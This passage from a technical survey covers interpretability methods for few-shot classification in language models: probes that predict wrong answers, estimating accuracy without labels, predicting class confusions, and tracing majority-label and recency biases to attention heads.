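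A direction can influence both the lens and the model but push their outputs in opposite ways. A second test checked for this by replacing the activation's values along the lens's ten most influential directions with values from a different input, then comparing the change in the lens's output with the change in the model's. In Pythia-160M, the two changes agreed better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Early readings are therefore less trustworthy than late ones, even with a tuned lens.

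For a task with two labels, a smaller version of this test should be enough. It replaces the hidden state's component along $E_A - E_B$ at the layer in question with the value from a query of the other class, then runs the rest of the model. If the early answer was real, the final margin should move in the same direction as the lens's margin on most queries, and by more than it does after a change of the same size along a random direction. If only the lens's margin changes, the early answer was probably an artefact.

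## Predicting which few-shot answers will be wrong

The experiments so far used queries whose correct labels the researchers already knew. Someone who runs the restaurant prompt on new reviews doesn't have those labels and would like to know which answers to distrust. There are three separate things to predict: whether a particular answer is wrong, which classes the model will confuse, and how accurate the prompt will be on a whole dataset.

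| Forecast | Input | Training data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this answer wrong? | Hidden state for one query | Several hundred prompts with known answers | One score per answer |
| Which classes will the model confuse? | Key vectors at the label tokens, plus a sample of unlabelled queries | None | One distance per pair of classes |
| How accurate will the prompt be? | Output confidences on an unlabelled test set | The same model's accuracy on other, labelled datasets | One estimated accuracy |

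In the restaurant example, the first forecast covers only the dry-fish review, while the third covers a larger set, such as the next thousand reviews. The second matters only with three or more classes, because two classes form a single pair.

### Correctness probes and answer probes

A *correctness probe* predicts directly whether the model's answer is right. The recipe is short:

1. Run the model on prompts with known answers and save the hidden state at the last token after every layer.
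2. Mark each of the model's answers as right or wrong.
3. For each layer, fit a logistic regression that predicts the mark from the hidden state.
4. Choose the layer on a second set of queries and measure performance on a third.

*Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge, trained its probes in a similar way, on hidden states that cover both the question and a candidate answer. A probe trained on 1,000 questions did almost as well as one trained on 2,000.

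The usual measure for such detectors is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, suppose a detector gives lower scores to more suspect answers. It scores two wrong answers −0.9 and 0.6, and three right answers 0.95, 0.7 and −0.55. The wrong answer scores lower in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

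Linear probes seem to be enough for most purposes. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicted success from activations before the model had generated any output, and replacing the linear probe with a small neural network improved the predictions only marginally or not at all. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, a model that reasons at length, where the neural network raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76.

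The other design starts from an *answer probe*, which is the kind of probe the previous section described: it predicts the correct label and has no information about whether the model got it right. It becomes an error detector when someone compares its prediction with the model's output. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, combine the comparison and the probe's confidence into a signed score:

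$$c = \mathrm{conf}_{\text{probe}} \cdot \big(2 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{probe} = \text{output}] - 1\big)$$

The bracket equals +1 when the probe's prediction matches the model's answer and −1 when it doesn't. If a probe predicts "negative" for the dry-fish review with confidence 0.9 and the model answers "positive", the score is −0.9. If the probe had predicted "positive" with the same confidence, the score would be +0.9.

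With only two labels, the signed score ranks answers in the same order as the probe's probability for the model's answer (0.1 in the first case, 0.9 in the second), so the formula adds nothing beyond that probability in a task like the restaurant one. With more labels, the two rankings can differ.

The choice between a correctness probe and an answer probe depends partly on how often the model fails. If the model is right 95% of the time, 1,000 labelled prompts contain only 50 errors for a correctness probe to learn from, while an answer probe can learn from all 1,000. But an answer probe's usefulness depends on how accurately it performs the task. If it can't distinguish complaints from compliments, its disagreements with the model don't help identify the model's errors.

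### Disagreement as a detector on a recall task

The preprint *Legible Failures* has the most careful test of the signed score. Each prompt listed eight entities with an obligation for each, such as "baker: sweep", followed by 64 random tokens as a distraction and a question about one of the entities. The pairs were new in every trial, so the model couldn't have learned them in training. The model's answer was whichever of 25 possible obligations had the highest logit, so the chance level was 0.04. Ravulapalli and colleagues used a stricter baseline of 1/8, or 0.125, the expected accuracy of guessing among the eight obligations in the prompt.

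They tested 16 open models with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted the probes on the first 200 of 600 trials, chose the layer on the next 200, and took all results from the last 200.

Two of the models made too few errors to analyse. On the trials that the other 14 got wrong, the probe's accuracy exceeded the baseline by 0.196 on average (95% interval 0.101 to 0.296). Its accuracy was roughly 0.32, so it was also wrong on about two thirds of these trials. Results varied a lot between models, from no improvement over the baseline to an accuracy of 0.65 for OPT-1.3B. Models that were better at the task tended to have more failures in which the probe could still decode the right answer.

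A probe could beat the baseline without using the pairings between entities and obligations, for instance by always picking the obligation mentioned last. To rule this out, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list fixed and asked about each of the eight entities in turn. A probe that gave the same answer every time would be right one time in eight. Their probe's answers changed with the question, and its accuracy was 0.371 above that one-in-eight level, which it exceeded on 15 of the 16 models.

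They then compared the signed score with three detectors that use only the model's output. *Confidence* here is the gap between the two highest logits. *Predictive entropy* measures how spread out the probabilities are, $H = -\sum_y p_y \ln p_y$. *Self-consistency* is the fraction of 16 answers sampled from the output distribution that match the most common one.

| Comparison | Mean difference in AUROC | 95% interval |
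|---|---|---|
| Signed score against confidence | +0.079 | 0.036 to 0.126 |
| Signed score against self-consistency | +0.065 | 0.016 to 0.117 |
| Signed score against predictive entropy | +0.025 | −0.025 to 0.078 |
| Probe confidence alone against confidence | +0.003 | −0.017 to 0.024 |

The probe's confidence adds nothing measurable to error prediction. This makes sense because a probe can be confident when it has found the right answer but the model has given a wrong one. Such an error can be detected only by comparing the probe's answer with the model's output.

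The signed score has no clear advantage over entropy (the interval for the difference includes zero), even though entropy needs no labels, no access to hidden states and almost no extra computation. The results for individual models suggest why. Entropy did better on seven of the 16 models, all of which answered fewer than 36% of trials correctly. The signed score did better on all seven models with an accuracy above 37%, by 0.014 to 0.205. Most of the weak models' probes also did poorly, so their disagreements were probably uninformative. Because this pattern was picked out after the fact from only 16 models, it is just a hint that probes are worth using on tasks the model can mostly do.

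Fitting a probe for every new situation would take a lot of work, so they also froze some probes and tested them on changed prompts. With new vocabulary, new distracting text or a different amount of it, the signed score still beat confidence by an average of 0.100 across six models. When they combined two changes, it fell below confidence on one of the six.

These results come from a recall task, not few-shot classification. The model has to look up bindings (entity–obligation pairs) in the prompt, which contains the exact answer. In the restaurant prompt, no line states whether dry fish is a complaint, so the model has to classify the review itself, and it may not have done so correctly at any layer. The comparison of detectors also differs with two labels, because confidence, entropy and the top probability all produce the same ranking. A gain over confidence would therefore also be a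 gain over entropy, but the recall task doesn't show how large it would be.

### Steering towards the probe's answer

A decodable answer may still be one that the model doesn't use. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested this by changing the hidden state at the last token whenever the probe and the output disagreed. They averaged the hidden states for each answer in the training trials, which gives a mean vector $\mu$ per answer, and then pushed the state from the mean for the model's answer *e* towards the mean for the probe's answer $\hat{c}$:

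$$h' = h + \alpha \, \|h\| \, \frac{\mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e}{\|\mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e\|}$$

With α = 0.5, the push is half as long as the hidden state. The remaining layers then run as usual. In the restaurant example, this would move the state away from the average "positive" answer and towards the average "negative" one. The procedure does not use the query's correct label.

On a version of the task with six pairs and a longer distraction, accuracy rose on all eight models tested, by 0.168 on average (interval 0.066 to 0.280). Pythia-1.4B gained the most, going from 0.323 to 0.752, while two models already near 0.89 gained 0.02 or less. A push of the same size in a random direction repaired only 2% to 18% of the errors, so the direction matters. The repair also made 3% to 36% of the right answers wrong, depending on the model, because the probe's answer sometimes differs from a correct output.

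The method transferred weakly to some other models. In a separate re-implementation that kept the intervention site fixed instead of tuning it for each model, the push repaired 25% to 59% of errors in four Pythia models but at most 19% in four others with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Even aiming the push at the true answer repaired only 13% to 38% of errors in the latter four. This low rate was due to the push's weak control over the output at the chosen layer, not to the probe.

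The repair is more useful as evidence about mechanism than as a practical tool, and Ravulapalli and colleagues treat it as a causal test. They cite two studies, one on hallucinations and one on a clinical task, in which similar interventions failed to correct errors that a probe could detect. Anyone who trusts the probe enough to steer the model with it could return the probe's answer instead.

### Evidence from few-shot classification itself

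Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the only clear test of correctness probes for few-shot classification, in *Easier to Judge than to Find*. They tested Llama 3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on five datasets: SST-2, AGNews, TREC, the five-class film-review dataset SST-5 and the entailment dataset MNLI. Each prompt had one random demonstration per class. They ran every training query with many random sets of demonstrations, marked each run as right or wrong, and trained a small neural network to predict the mark from the last layer's hidden state.

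They report that the probe separates successes from failures well, but their main analysis doesn't compare it with the model's output probabilities. It's therefore unclear whether the hidden state adds any information beyond the entropy of those probabilities.

A second problem is that the probe may only be detecting hard queries. On SST-5, Llama answered 44% of test queries correctly with about 96% of demonstration sets, and another 38% correctly with about 1% of sets. Wang, Yang and colleagues sort queries into four groups by this success rate. Their figures imply that a detector given only a query's group, with no information about the demonstrations, would reach an AUROC of about 0.96. A probe that can judge difficulty would therefore get a high AUROC almost automatically, even if it couldn't tell a good prompt from a bad one for the same query.

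*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found the same problem in models that write out their reasoning. Hidden states from early in the reasoning did little to improve predictions across questions once the baseline included each question's difficulty, but they could still separate a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. Comparing answers to the same question is the fairer test because difficulty can't help. Probes that see only the question, such as those in *No Answer Needed* (2025), can't make that comparison because both answers start from the same hidden state.

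In few-shot classification, the equivalent test would keep the dry-fish review and change the demonstrations. If the probe's score falls on the prompts where the model misclassifies the review, the probe is detecting more than the review's difficulty. Label bias is also a confound, because a correctness probe can do well on a biased model by detecting which label the model chose.

Wang, Yang and colleagues used their predictors to choose demonstrations. A router first estimates a query's difficulty from its text alone. A judge then checks random sets of demonstrations one at a time and accepts the first that it predicts will succeed. This raised average accuracy from 73.3% with random demonstrations to 77.6% on Llama, and from 77.8% to 82.9% on Qwen. Only the judge for the most fragile queries uses the large model's hidden states. The judges for easier queries are small text classifiers,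 which is another sign that much of the predictable failure can be detected from the text.

The system also attaches a warning to a query when it predicts that no demonstrations will work. It flagged 2.2% of queries, and 88.3% of those failed with nearly all demonstrations. But queries that fail this way made up about 17% of the test sets on average, so the warnings caught only about one in nine of them, and users learn little when no warning appears.

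The closest evidence for answer probes comes from Liu's experiment, in which Llama-3.2-1B got every answer wrong even though its middle layers held the right label. Comparing the probe's answer with the model's output would have flagged nearly all of those errors. But every demonstration in that prompt was deliberately wrong, and a detector that works in such an extreme case may do much worse on ordinary mistakes.

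### Alternatives that need no record of right and wrong answers

One alternative uses only the model's outputs. *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-context Learning* (2022) found that few-shot predictions are more often wrong when they change in response to slight changes in the prompt. Its method runs each query under several altered prompts and declines to answer if the predictions differ too much. If the dry-fish review came out "positive" under three orderings of the demonstrations and "negative" under two, it would be a good candidate for a human to check. This method worked better than using the top probability on tasks where predictions were generally sensitive, and worse on tasks where they were stable. The correlations supporting this pattern are weak (0.28 and −0.17), and each query requires several runs of the model.

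Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, use attention heads to separate two reasons for doubt. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from the data, for example when two similar complaints in the prompt have different labels. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model's own limits, such as a query unlike anything it can handle. Their procedure has four steps:

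1. Find the heads that carry the task. Give the model prompts with shuffled labels, replace one head's output with its average from correct prompts, and see how far the right answer's probability recovers.
2. For a new prompt, add up those heads' outputs at the last token. Chung and colleagues call the sum a *self-function vector*.
3. Add this vector to the hidden state at a chosen layer and record the new label probabilities.
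4. Take the entropy of the new probabilities as the aleatoric part, and the original entropy minus the new one as the epistemic part.

In the restaurant prompt, the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67 nats. If the vector sharpened them to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy would fall to 0.33. The aleatoric part would be 0.33 and the epistemic part 0.35. This would suggest that the demonstrations are fairly clear but the model hasn't fully learned the task from them.

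Chung and colleagues report that this method measures uncertainty more reliably than existing ones and is competitive at detecting hallucinations. Step 1 needs labelled examples, but no one has to record which of the model's answers were right. The split is only approximate, because in theory it requires an average over many plausible readings of the task, but the method uses a single injected vector. If that vector moved the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.5, the epistemic part would be slightly negative, even though an amount of uncertainty can't be negative.

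### Correct, incorrect and irrelevant context

A wrong answer may come from the context rather than the query, as with the permuted demonstrations in Halawi's experiments. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked whether activations show how good the context is, using documents as context, without demonstrations. For TriviaQA questions, they used the original evidence document, the same document with the right answer replaced by a wrong one, and an unrelated document. Llama 3-8B answered 71% of questions correctly with no document, 89% with the original, 36% with the altered version and 58% with the unrelated document.

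They scored each document with two quantities from the activations. The *external context score* (ECS) is the similarity between the model's last hidden state and the context tokens it attended to most. The *parametric knowledge score* (PKS) measures how much the feed-forward layers change the prediction, by comparing logit-lens distributions before and after each one. The combined score is

$$\Psi = \mathrm{ECS} - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{PKS}$$

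where λ puts the two on the same scale. A high value means that the model relies on the document more than on what it learned in training.

Averaged over four models, the correct document scored higher than the incorrect one for 79.2% of questions, and higher than the irrelevant one for 84.3%. When the models were asked for a confidence rating instead, the correct document was rated higher than the incorrect one only about 20% of the time. Ties may explain part of that low figure, because this measure counts them as failures, so a model that rates everything 90 out of 100 would fail on every question.

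The score ranks two documents for the same question, so a user with only one prompt can't use it to judge whether that prompt's document is bad. The score might also reflect agreement with the model's memory rather than correctness. An altered document about a famous person contradicts facts the model has memorized, and the feed-forward layers may respond to that conflict. With arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", there is no memory to contradict, so the score may not detect wrong demonstrations.

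Liu, Jain and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether answers given without any document were correct, on TriviaQA and on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. They report an accuracy of about 75%, which should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome. On TriviaQA, the best hidden-state classifier for Gemma 2 9B was right 78.5% of the time, while always guessing "correct" would have been right 73.5% of the time.

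On TriviaQA, classifiers trained on hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the model, and classifiers trained on logit-lens features from all layers reached 0.75 to 0.85. The most important logit-lens features were the entropy and the answer's log-probability at the final layer, which are close to ordinary output confidence. But features from the earlier layers alone did better than features from the final layer alone. So on factual questions without demonstrations, the earlier layers seem to add information beyond output confidence.

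### Which classes the model will confuse

When a task has several classes, errors tend to concentrate in a few pairs of classes. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) predict those pairs from the key vectors of the label tokens in the demonstrations. They found that late layers draw the answer from these tokens. If two label tokens have similar key vectors, they match the last token's query vector about equally well and get similar attention whatever the input is, so the model is likely to confuse the two classes.

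A plain distance between key vectors would be misleading, because some directions in that space hardly matter. The method therefore weights each direction by how much the query vectors vary along it:

1. Put one demonstration per class in the prompt and save the key vector *k* at each label token.
2. Run many unlabelled queries and save the query vector at the last token for each.
3. Subtract the mean query vector and find the *M* directions $v_1, \ldots, v_M$ with the most variation, along with the standard deviation $\sigma_m$ for each.
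4. Convert each key vector into the features $\hat{k}_m = \sigma_m v_m^\top k$.
5. Compute the distance between every two labels and divide by the largest distance:

$$\text{Confusion}^{\text{pred}}_{ij} = \frac{\|\hat{k}_i - \hat{k}_j\|}{\max_{s \neq t} \|\hat{k}_s - \hat{k}_t\|}$$

Despite the name, a low value predicts more confusion. Apart from the directions that step 3 drops, the distance in the numerator is the standard deviation, across queries, of the difference between the two labels' match scores. When it is near zero, that difference is almost the same for every query, so attention can't separate the two classes.

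In an invented example, queries vary along two directions, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The key vectors are (1, 3) for "Entity", (1.2, −1) for "Description" and (4, 3) for "Number". By plain distance, "Entity" is closer to "Number" (3.0) than to "Description" (4.0). When the difference along each direction is multiplied by that direction's standard deviation, "Entity" is 6.0 from "Number" and 2.0 from "Description". The predicted confusion is therefore between "Entity" and "Description", because they differ mainly along the direction in which queries barely vary.

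Wang, Li and colleagues tested this on GPT2-XL with TREC, which sorts questions into six types. They used all 500 test questions and set *M* = 10, though values from 5 to 200 gave similar results. To find how much the model actually confused two classes, they took the questions from both and used AUROC to measure how well the model's probabilities separated them. This removes most of the effect of label bias, since a constant preference for one label doesn't change the ranking of the questions.

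The prediction picked out the pair that the model confused most, Description and Entity. It also did reasonably well on two other confusing pairs, Entity with Abbreviation and Description with Abbreviation. The only evidence is a pair of heatmaps showing the predicted and real values, without a correlation coefficient, for one old model on one dataset with 15 pairs of classes. The prediction is also symmetric, so it can't show whether the model will label entities as descriptions or descriptions as entities. It is useless for two labels, because the only distance is divided by itself and always equals 1.

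Even so, this check takes little compute and needs no labels beyond those in the demonstrations, so it is a reasonable first step on a task with many classes. If the model represents two label tokens similarly, someone can try different label words or add clearer demonstrations for those classes before collecting test labels.

### How accurate the prompt will be on a dataset

Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, estimate a prompt's overall accuracy from the distribution of its confidences. The simplest approach would be to take the average confidence as the estimate, which works if the model's confidence is well calibrated. Models are often overconfident, though, so Fu and colleagues learn the relation between confidence and accuracy from other datasets:

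1. Run the prompt on each unlabelled test input and record the probability of the top label, rescaled so that the labels' probabilities sum to one.
2. Sort these confidences and keep evenly spaced percentiles, 20 or 100 of them. This list is the *confidence profile*.
3. Make profiles in the same way for many labelled datasets and prompts, and measure the model's true accuracy on each.
4. Train a small *meta-model* to predict accuracy from the profile, and apply it to the new dataset.

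For answers without a fixed set of labels, the method uses the log-likelihood of the generated text instead of the top label's probability. In both cases it needs only the model's outputs, not its hidden states.

Fu and colleagues tested it on OPT and LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using 91 question-answering datasets, some multiple-choice and some open-ended, and three to five demonstrations per prompt. The four models and three collections of datasets gave 12 settings. The best kind of meta-model, based on decision trees, was off by 5.9 percentage points on average. In eight of the 12 settings, the best meta-model for that setting beat every simpler method.

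The results were uneven. In the best setting, OPT-13B on multiple-choice datasets, the average error was 2.5 points. Estimating accuracy that closely from labelled examples would have taken about 128 of them. In the worst setting, LLaMA-13B on the same datasets, the error was 11 to 12 points, while averaging the confidences gave an error of 8.6. On MMLU, always guessing the average accuracy of the other datasets beat the meta-model for three of the four models. The OPT models had about 27% accuracy on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so there was little variation to predict.

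Fu and colleagues also tried hidden states. They averaged the last-layer hidden state at the last token over the whole dataset, compressed the result, and used it as input to the meta-model:

| Input to the meta-model | Mean error (points) |
|---|---|
| Confidence profile | 6.27 |
| Averaged hidden state | 8.34 |
| Both | 7.36 |

Hidden states made the estimates worse, even when combined with the confidences. One likely reason is that an average hidden state mostly reflects the dataset's topic, and a meta-model trained on a few dozen datasets can easily learn spurious links between topic and accuracy. Averaging also removes the differences between queries, which a correctness probe relies on. This result covers only one crude summary of the hidden states, and a better one might help.

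The estimates are too coarse for choosing between prompts. When Fu and colleagues used them to pick a prompt for each dataset, the chosen prompts achieved on average only 15.6% of the improvement that the best prompt offered. A confidence profile can also miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. If every demonstration had the wrong label, the model might give confident wrong answers throughout, and its profile could look like that of an accurate prompt.

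### Choosing a method by labels and access

The meta-model saved an average of about 40 labels per dataset, which isn't many. If the true accuracy is 70%, measuring it directly with 40 labelled examples gives an average error of about 6 points, and using 100 examples reduces that to less than 4. Labelling a hundred examples is therefore the better way to estimate dataset accuracy when it's feasible. Confidence profiles are useful when each label needs a doctor or a lawyer, or when there are very many tasks.

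| Available | Reasonable choice | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities, no labels | Entropy over the labels | Misses confident errors |
| Several runs per query, no labels | Sensitivity to prompt changes | Cost, and gains only on some tasks |
| Output probabilities and other labelled datasets | Confidence profile | Gives one number for the whole dataset |
| About 100 labels from the task | Direct measurement of accuracy | Doesn't identify the wrong answers |
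| Hidden states and attention, unlabelled queries, three or more classes | Distances between label-token keys | Tested on one model and one dataset |
| Hidden states and several hundred labels | Answer probe with the signed score | May not beat entropy |

Entropy should be the baseline for predicting whether a single answer is wrong, and a probe should have to beat it on held-out queries from the same task. No one has yet clearly shown that a probe can do this for few-shot classification. A probe is most likely to help when something in the prompt, such as bad demonstrations, makes the model confidently wrong, because the error can then sometimes be detected from the hidden state but not from the output.

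With several hundred labels, the answer probe's own accuracy is also worth checking. If the probe is more accurate than the model, its answers can replace the model's, and disagreements between the two are no longer needed to find errors. If they are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, the cases where they disagree are useful for a human to review.

The share of any detector's flags that are false alarms depends on how often the model is wrong. For example, one detector might flag 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the model gets 300 of 1,000 reviews wrong, the detector flags 240 errors and 70 correct answers. If the model gets only 50 wrong, the detector flags 40 errors and 95 correct answers, so most of the flags are false alarms, although the AUROC hasn't changed. The threshold therefore has to be based on labelled examples with a realistic error rate and on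 how many reviews someone is willing to check by hand.

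## Tracing label biases to attention heads and feed-forward layers

A detector can flag the dry-fish answer without showing which bias made the model answer "positive", and a correction aimed at one bias may not affect the others. Researchers separate the biases by tracing the label logits back to the attention heads and feed-forward layers that produced them. To do this, they need to know how a model normally gets from the demonstrations to an answer.

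### How label tokens carry the demonstrations to the query

Wang, Li and colleagues, who used label tokens to predict which classes a model confuses, also found that these tokens collect information about their demonstrations in the early layers. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, divide the whole process into three steps:

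1. The model encodes each review in the hidden state of the token just before its label, such as the colon after "Sentiment".
2. Attention heads copy that encoding into the label token.
3. At the last token of the prompt, later heads find the label tokens whose copied encoding resembles the query's, and copy their labels.

They looked for these steps in Llama 3 and Falcon models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using six datasets and four demonstrations per prompt. To study step 2, they counted the heads in which a label token's attention to the colon before it is at least five times the average. Replacing the correct label with a wrong one barely changed the count, so the copying doesn't depend on whether the label fits the text. If a prompt labels a complaint "positive", that label token still stores the complaint. Later heads can then copy the wrong label to a similar query, as the false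 induction heads do in Halawi's experiments.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* examines steps 2 and 3 in more detail in three base models (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B). The prompts contain short sentences, up to twelve demonstrations and mostly arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". According to the paper, each label token holds a *value* (the label's identity) and a *key* (the class of the sentence before it). Attention heads use separate matrices for keys and values, so researchers can change one without changing the other.

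In the first experiment, swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt lowered Qwen's margin for the original answer by 7.18 nats. The researchers then reran the original prompt with activations pasted in from the swapped one, a technique called *patching*. Patching only the values at the label tokens, in layers 21 to 29 of 36, reproduced 86% of the drop.

The second experiment kept the labels fixed and replaced one demonstration sentence with a sentence of the other class. The margin fell by 2.87 nats, and patching only the keys at the label tokens in the same layers accounted for 2.35 nats of that drop. Replacing the sentence with a different one of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. The sentence therefore affects the answer almost entirely through its class.

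About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class into the label tokens. About ninety heads in the upper layers, the *readers*, match the query against the label tokens' keys and copy the labels. No single reader is essential. Removing the most important one loses 0.09 nats, removing twenty together loses 0.74, and removing twenty random heads loses nothing. There are many readers partly because no head in Qwen directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads.

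Yu and Ananiadou found a much more concentrated effect in Llama-7B and GPT-J. In each model they picked six heads that raise the probability of "foo" and six that raise "bar", then set their parameters to zero. These are the average accuracies in percent over five datasets:

| Model | Correct label | All heads | Without "foo" heads | Without "bar" heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | foo | 86.0 | near 0 | 99.3 |
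| Llama-7B | bar | 89.0 | 99.2 | 35.4 |
| GPT-J | foo | 81.4 | 10.6 | 98.9 |
| GPT-J | bar | 94.1 | 99.9 | 51.4 |

Removing the "foo" heads makes the models answer "bar" almost every time, whichever label is correct. These heads seem to be label-specific, since general damage would be unlikely to have opposite effects on the two labels, but Yu and Ananiadou report no comparison with random heads. The table probably exaggerates how much these heads contribute. If most margins are small, a modest shift towards "bar" is enough to flip the "foo" answers, and accuracy collapses even though many other heads still contribute.

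The readers also depend on repeated labels. In Qwen, accuracy was about 20% with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Sixteen early heads detect that a label has occurred before, and the resulting signal at the last token lowers the readers' attention to the first token of the prompt. That token acts as an *attention sink*, which receives the attention the heads don't give to the labels. Only one label in the prompt has to repeat. In the restaurant prompt, "negative" occurs once but "positive" occurs three times, so the readers should be able to retrieve either label.

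### Majority-label bias and the ln 3 threshold

The single "negative" label still has to compete with three "positive" ones. Suppose a reader matches the dry-fish review against the four label tokens and gives each "positive" the same attention logit (the match score before the softmax). Let the logit of "negative" be higher by *L*. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so the attention on "negative" relative to the total on "positive" is

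$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{negative}}}{\alpha_{\text{positive}}} = \frac{e^L}{3}$$

The other tokens, including the sink, reduce the attention on both labels by the same factor, so they don't affect the ratio. The head copies more "negative" than "positive" only if $e^L > 3$, so *L* must exceed ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. With a lead of 0.7 nats, "negative" would get 40% of the attention on labels and "positive" 60%, even though the head has correctly matched the complaint with a complaint. For other prompts, the threshold is the log of the ratio of non-matching to matching labels, which is zero when the classes are balanced. The derivation assumes that the head copies both labels with equal strength.

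Most reader heads seem to have a lead smaller than 1.1 nats. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, a single reader head typically favours the matching class by 0.2 to 0.4 nats. The sharpest ones in Qwen put up to 80% of their attention on the matching labels when each class has six demonstrations. At 80%, the other class gets at most 20%, so the lead is at least ln 4, or 1.4 nats. If these figures carried over to the restaurant prompt, a few sharp heads would copy "negative", and most of the others would copy "positive" more than "negative".

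Yu and Ananiadou tested the effect of label counts by deleting the last demonstration from prompts with two "bar" demonstrations followed by two "foo" ones, where "foo" was the correct answer. In both models, total attention on "foo" labels fell in the "foo" heads, and attention on "bar" labels rose in the "bar" heads. This fits the derivation, but the result was nearly guaranteed, because deleting a token from a softmax removes its share and raises the shares of the remaining tokens. The deleted demonstration was also the one nearest the query, so recency may have contributed.

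A second, more convincing experiment in the same paper used two to four demonstrations per label in random order, then removed one at random. When "foo" was correct, removing a "foo" demonstration lowered accuracy and removing a "bar" demonstration raised it, except in GPT-J on financial news. The two changes totaled 9 to 23 percentage points in Llama-7B and 3 to 8 in GPT-J, depending on the dataset.

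The count matters less in longer prompts. The circuit study fitted a softmax formula to each reader's attention on the matching labels:

$$\text{attention on matching labels} = \frac{k\,e^L}{k\,e^L + d + c}$$

Here *k* is the number of demonstrations from the query's class, *d* is the number from other classes, and the constant *c* covers ordinary tokens and the sink. When fitted on twelve-demonstration prompts with two to six classes, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. It also worked fairly well for prompts with one demonstration per class.

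With eighteen demonstrations, a softmax with fixed constants predicted too much attention for more than 90% of heads. One reader head in Qwen put 0.18 of its attention on six matching labels and 0.19 on nine, when the softmax could have given the nine as much as 0.25. Each head seems to give matching labels a roughly fixed total amount of attention, so each label gets less as their number grows. The ln 3 calculation is therefore a reasonable guide for short prompts, but it may overstate the effect of a majority label among, say, twenty demonstrations.

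The study's prompts all had equal numbers of each class, so it never measured majority-label bias. This also weakens its claim that the last feed-forward layers favour the most frequent label, since no label is more frequent than the others in a balanced prompt. In the measurements, these layers work against the answer. They reduce an average margin of 0.68 nats by 0.11, and when a change to the prompt reverses the correct answer, they counteract the reversal by 0.25 nats. A preference for frequent labels is one possible explanation, which a test with unbalanced prompts could check.

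### Three accounts of recency bias

Attention logits depend on a token's position as well as its content. Yu and Ananiadou attribute recency bias to the positional term, which they think raises the scores of later tokens. When they moved the "foo" demonstrations from the end of the prompt to the beginning, attention on "foo" fell and attention on "bar" rose. Removing the positional term from the twelve heads they had identified shifted attention from near labels to far ones, but a gap between the two orders remained. Across four orders of the demonstrations, the attention scores still varied about 60% as much as before.

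They suspect that the rest comes from earlier layers. Cho and colleagues found that the hidden states encoding two texts are more alike when the texts are close together in the prompt, even if their contents differ. Earlier layers may therefore make a query's encoding resemble that of the demonstration just before it, and a head that matches by similarity would then favour that demonstration even without a positional term of its own.

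Zhou and colleagues trace recency bias to individual attention heads. They gave Llama-2 7B one positive and one negative film review as demonstrations, followed by 40 test reviews, half of them positive. Head 29 in layer 16 attended much more to the second demonstration, whatever the test review's class, and still did so when they swapped the two demonstrations. Its output therefore favoured the last label. It is one of eight heads that they often identified as biased across different tasks.

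Head 19 in the same layer gave the two positions nearly equal attention on average, but for 35 of 40 reviews it attended more to the demonstration with the matching label. If all 1,024 heads in Llama-2 7B were guessing, the chance that any of them would reach 35 is below one in a thousand. Two heads in one layer can therefore play very different roles. Zhou and colleagues don't report what happens to the model's recency bias when they remove head 29 alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much of that bias comes from this head.

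*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* also identifies heads that counteract the readers' bias toward later labels. In Qwen, the readers' attention logits rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label in the prompt to the last, while 24 heads in layers 22 to 34, which the paper calls *brakes*, lower the logit of the most recent label. Removing the brakes raised the average margin, initially 0.68 nats, by 1.39 nats, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. Without the brakes, the model preferred whichever label came last.

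Removing the brakes raises the average margin even though it makes the model more biased. The brakes weaken the labels that the readers copy, including correct ones, so without them the correct label gains on average. But averaging over balanced prompts hides the effect of label order. Suppose the margin without brakes were +4.6 when the last label is right and −0.4 when it is wrong. The mean would be +2.1, three times the original, but the model would still get every prompt with a wrong last label wrong.

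Even with some components counteracting them, the label biases cancel only on average. Changing the order of twelve demonstrations moved the margin by more than 1 nat on half the prompts, which is enough to reverse many answers when the average margin is 0.68 nats.

The other two models also have opposing heads. In SmolLM3, three heads account for most of the order effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, no single head changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats, but removing the 24 strongest candidates together raised it by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads. The origin of the opposing heads is unclear. Fine-tuning on long prompts, where recency lowers accuracy, did not strengthen them, although the researchers expected it to.

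| Account | Models | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional terms in attention | Llama-7B, GPT-J | Removing the term shifts attention to earlier labels | More than half of the variation across orders remains |
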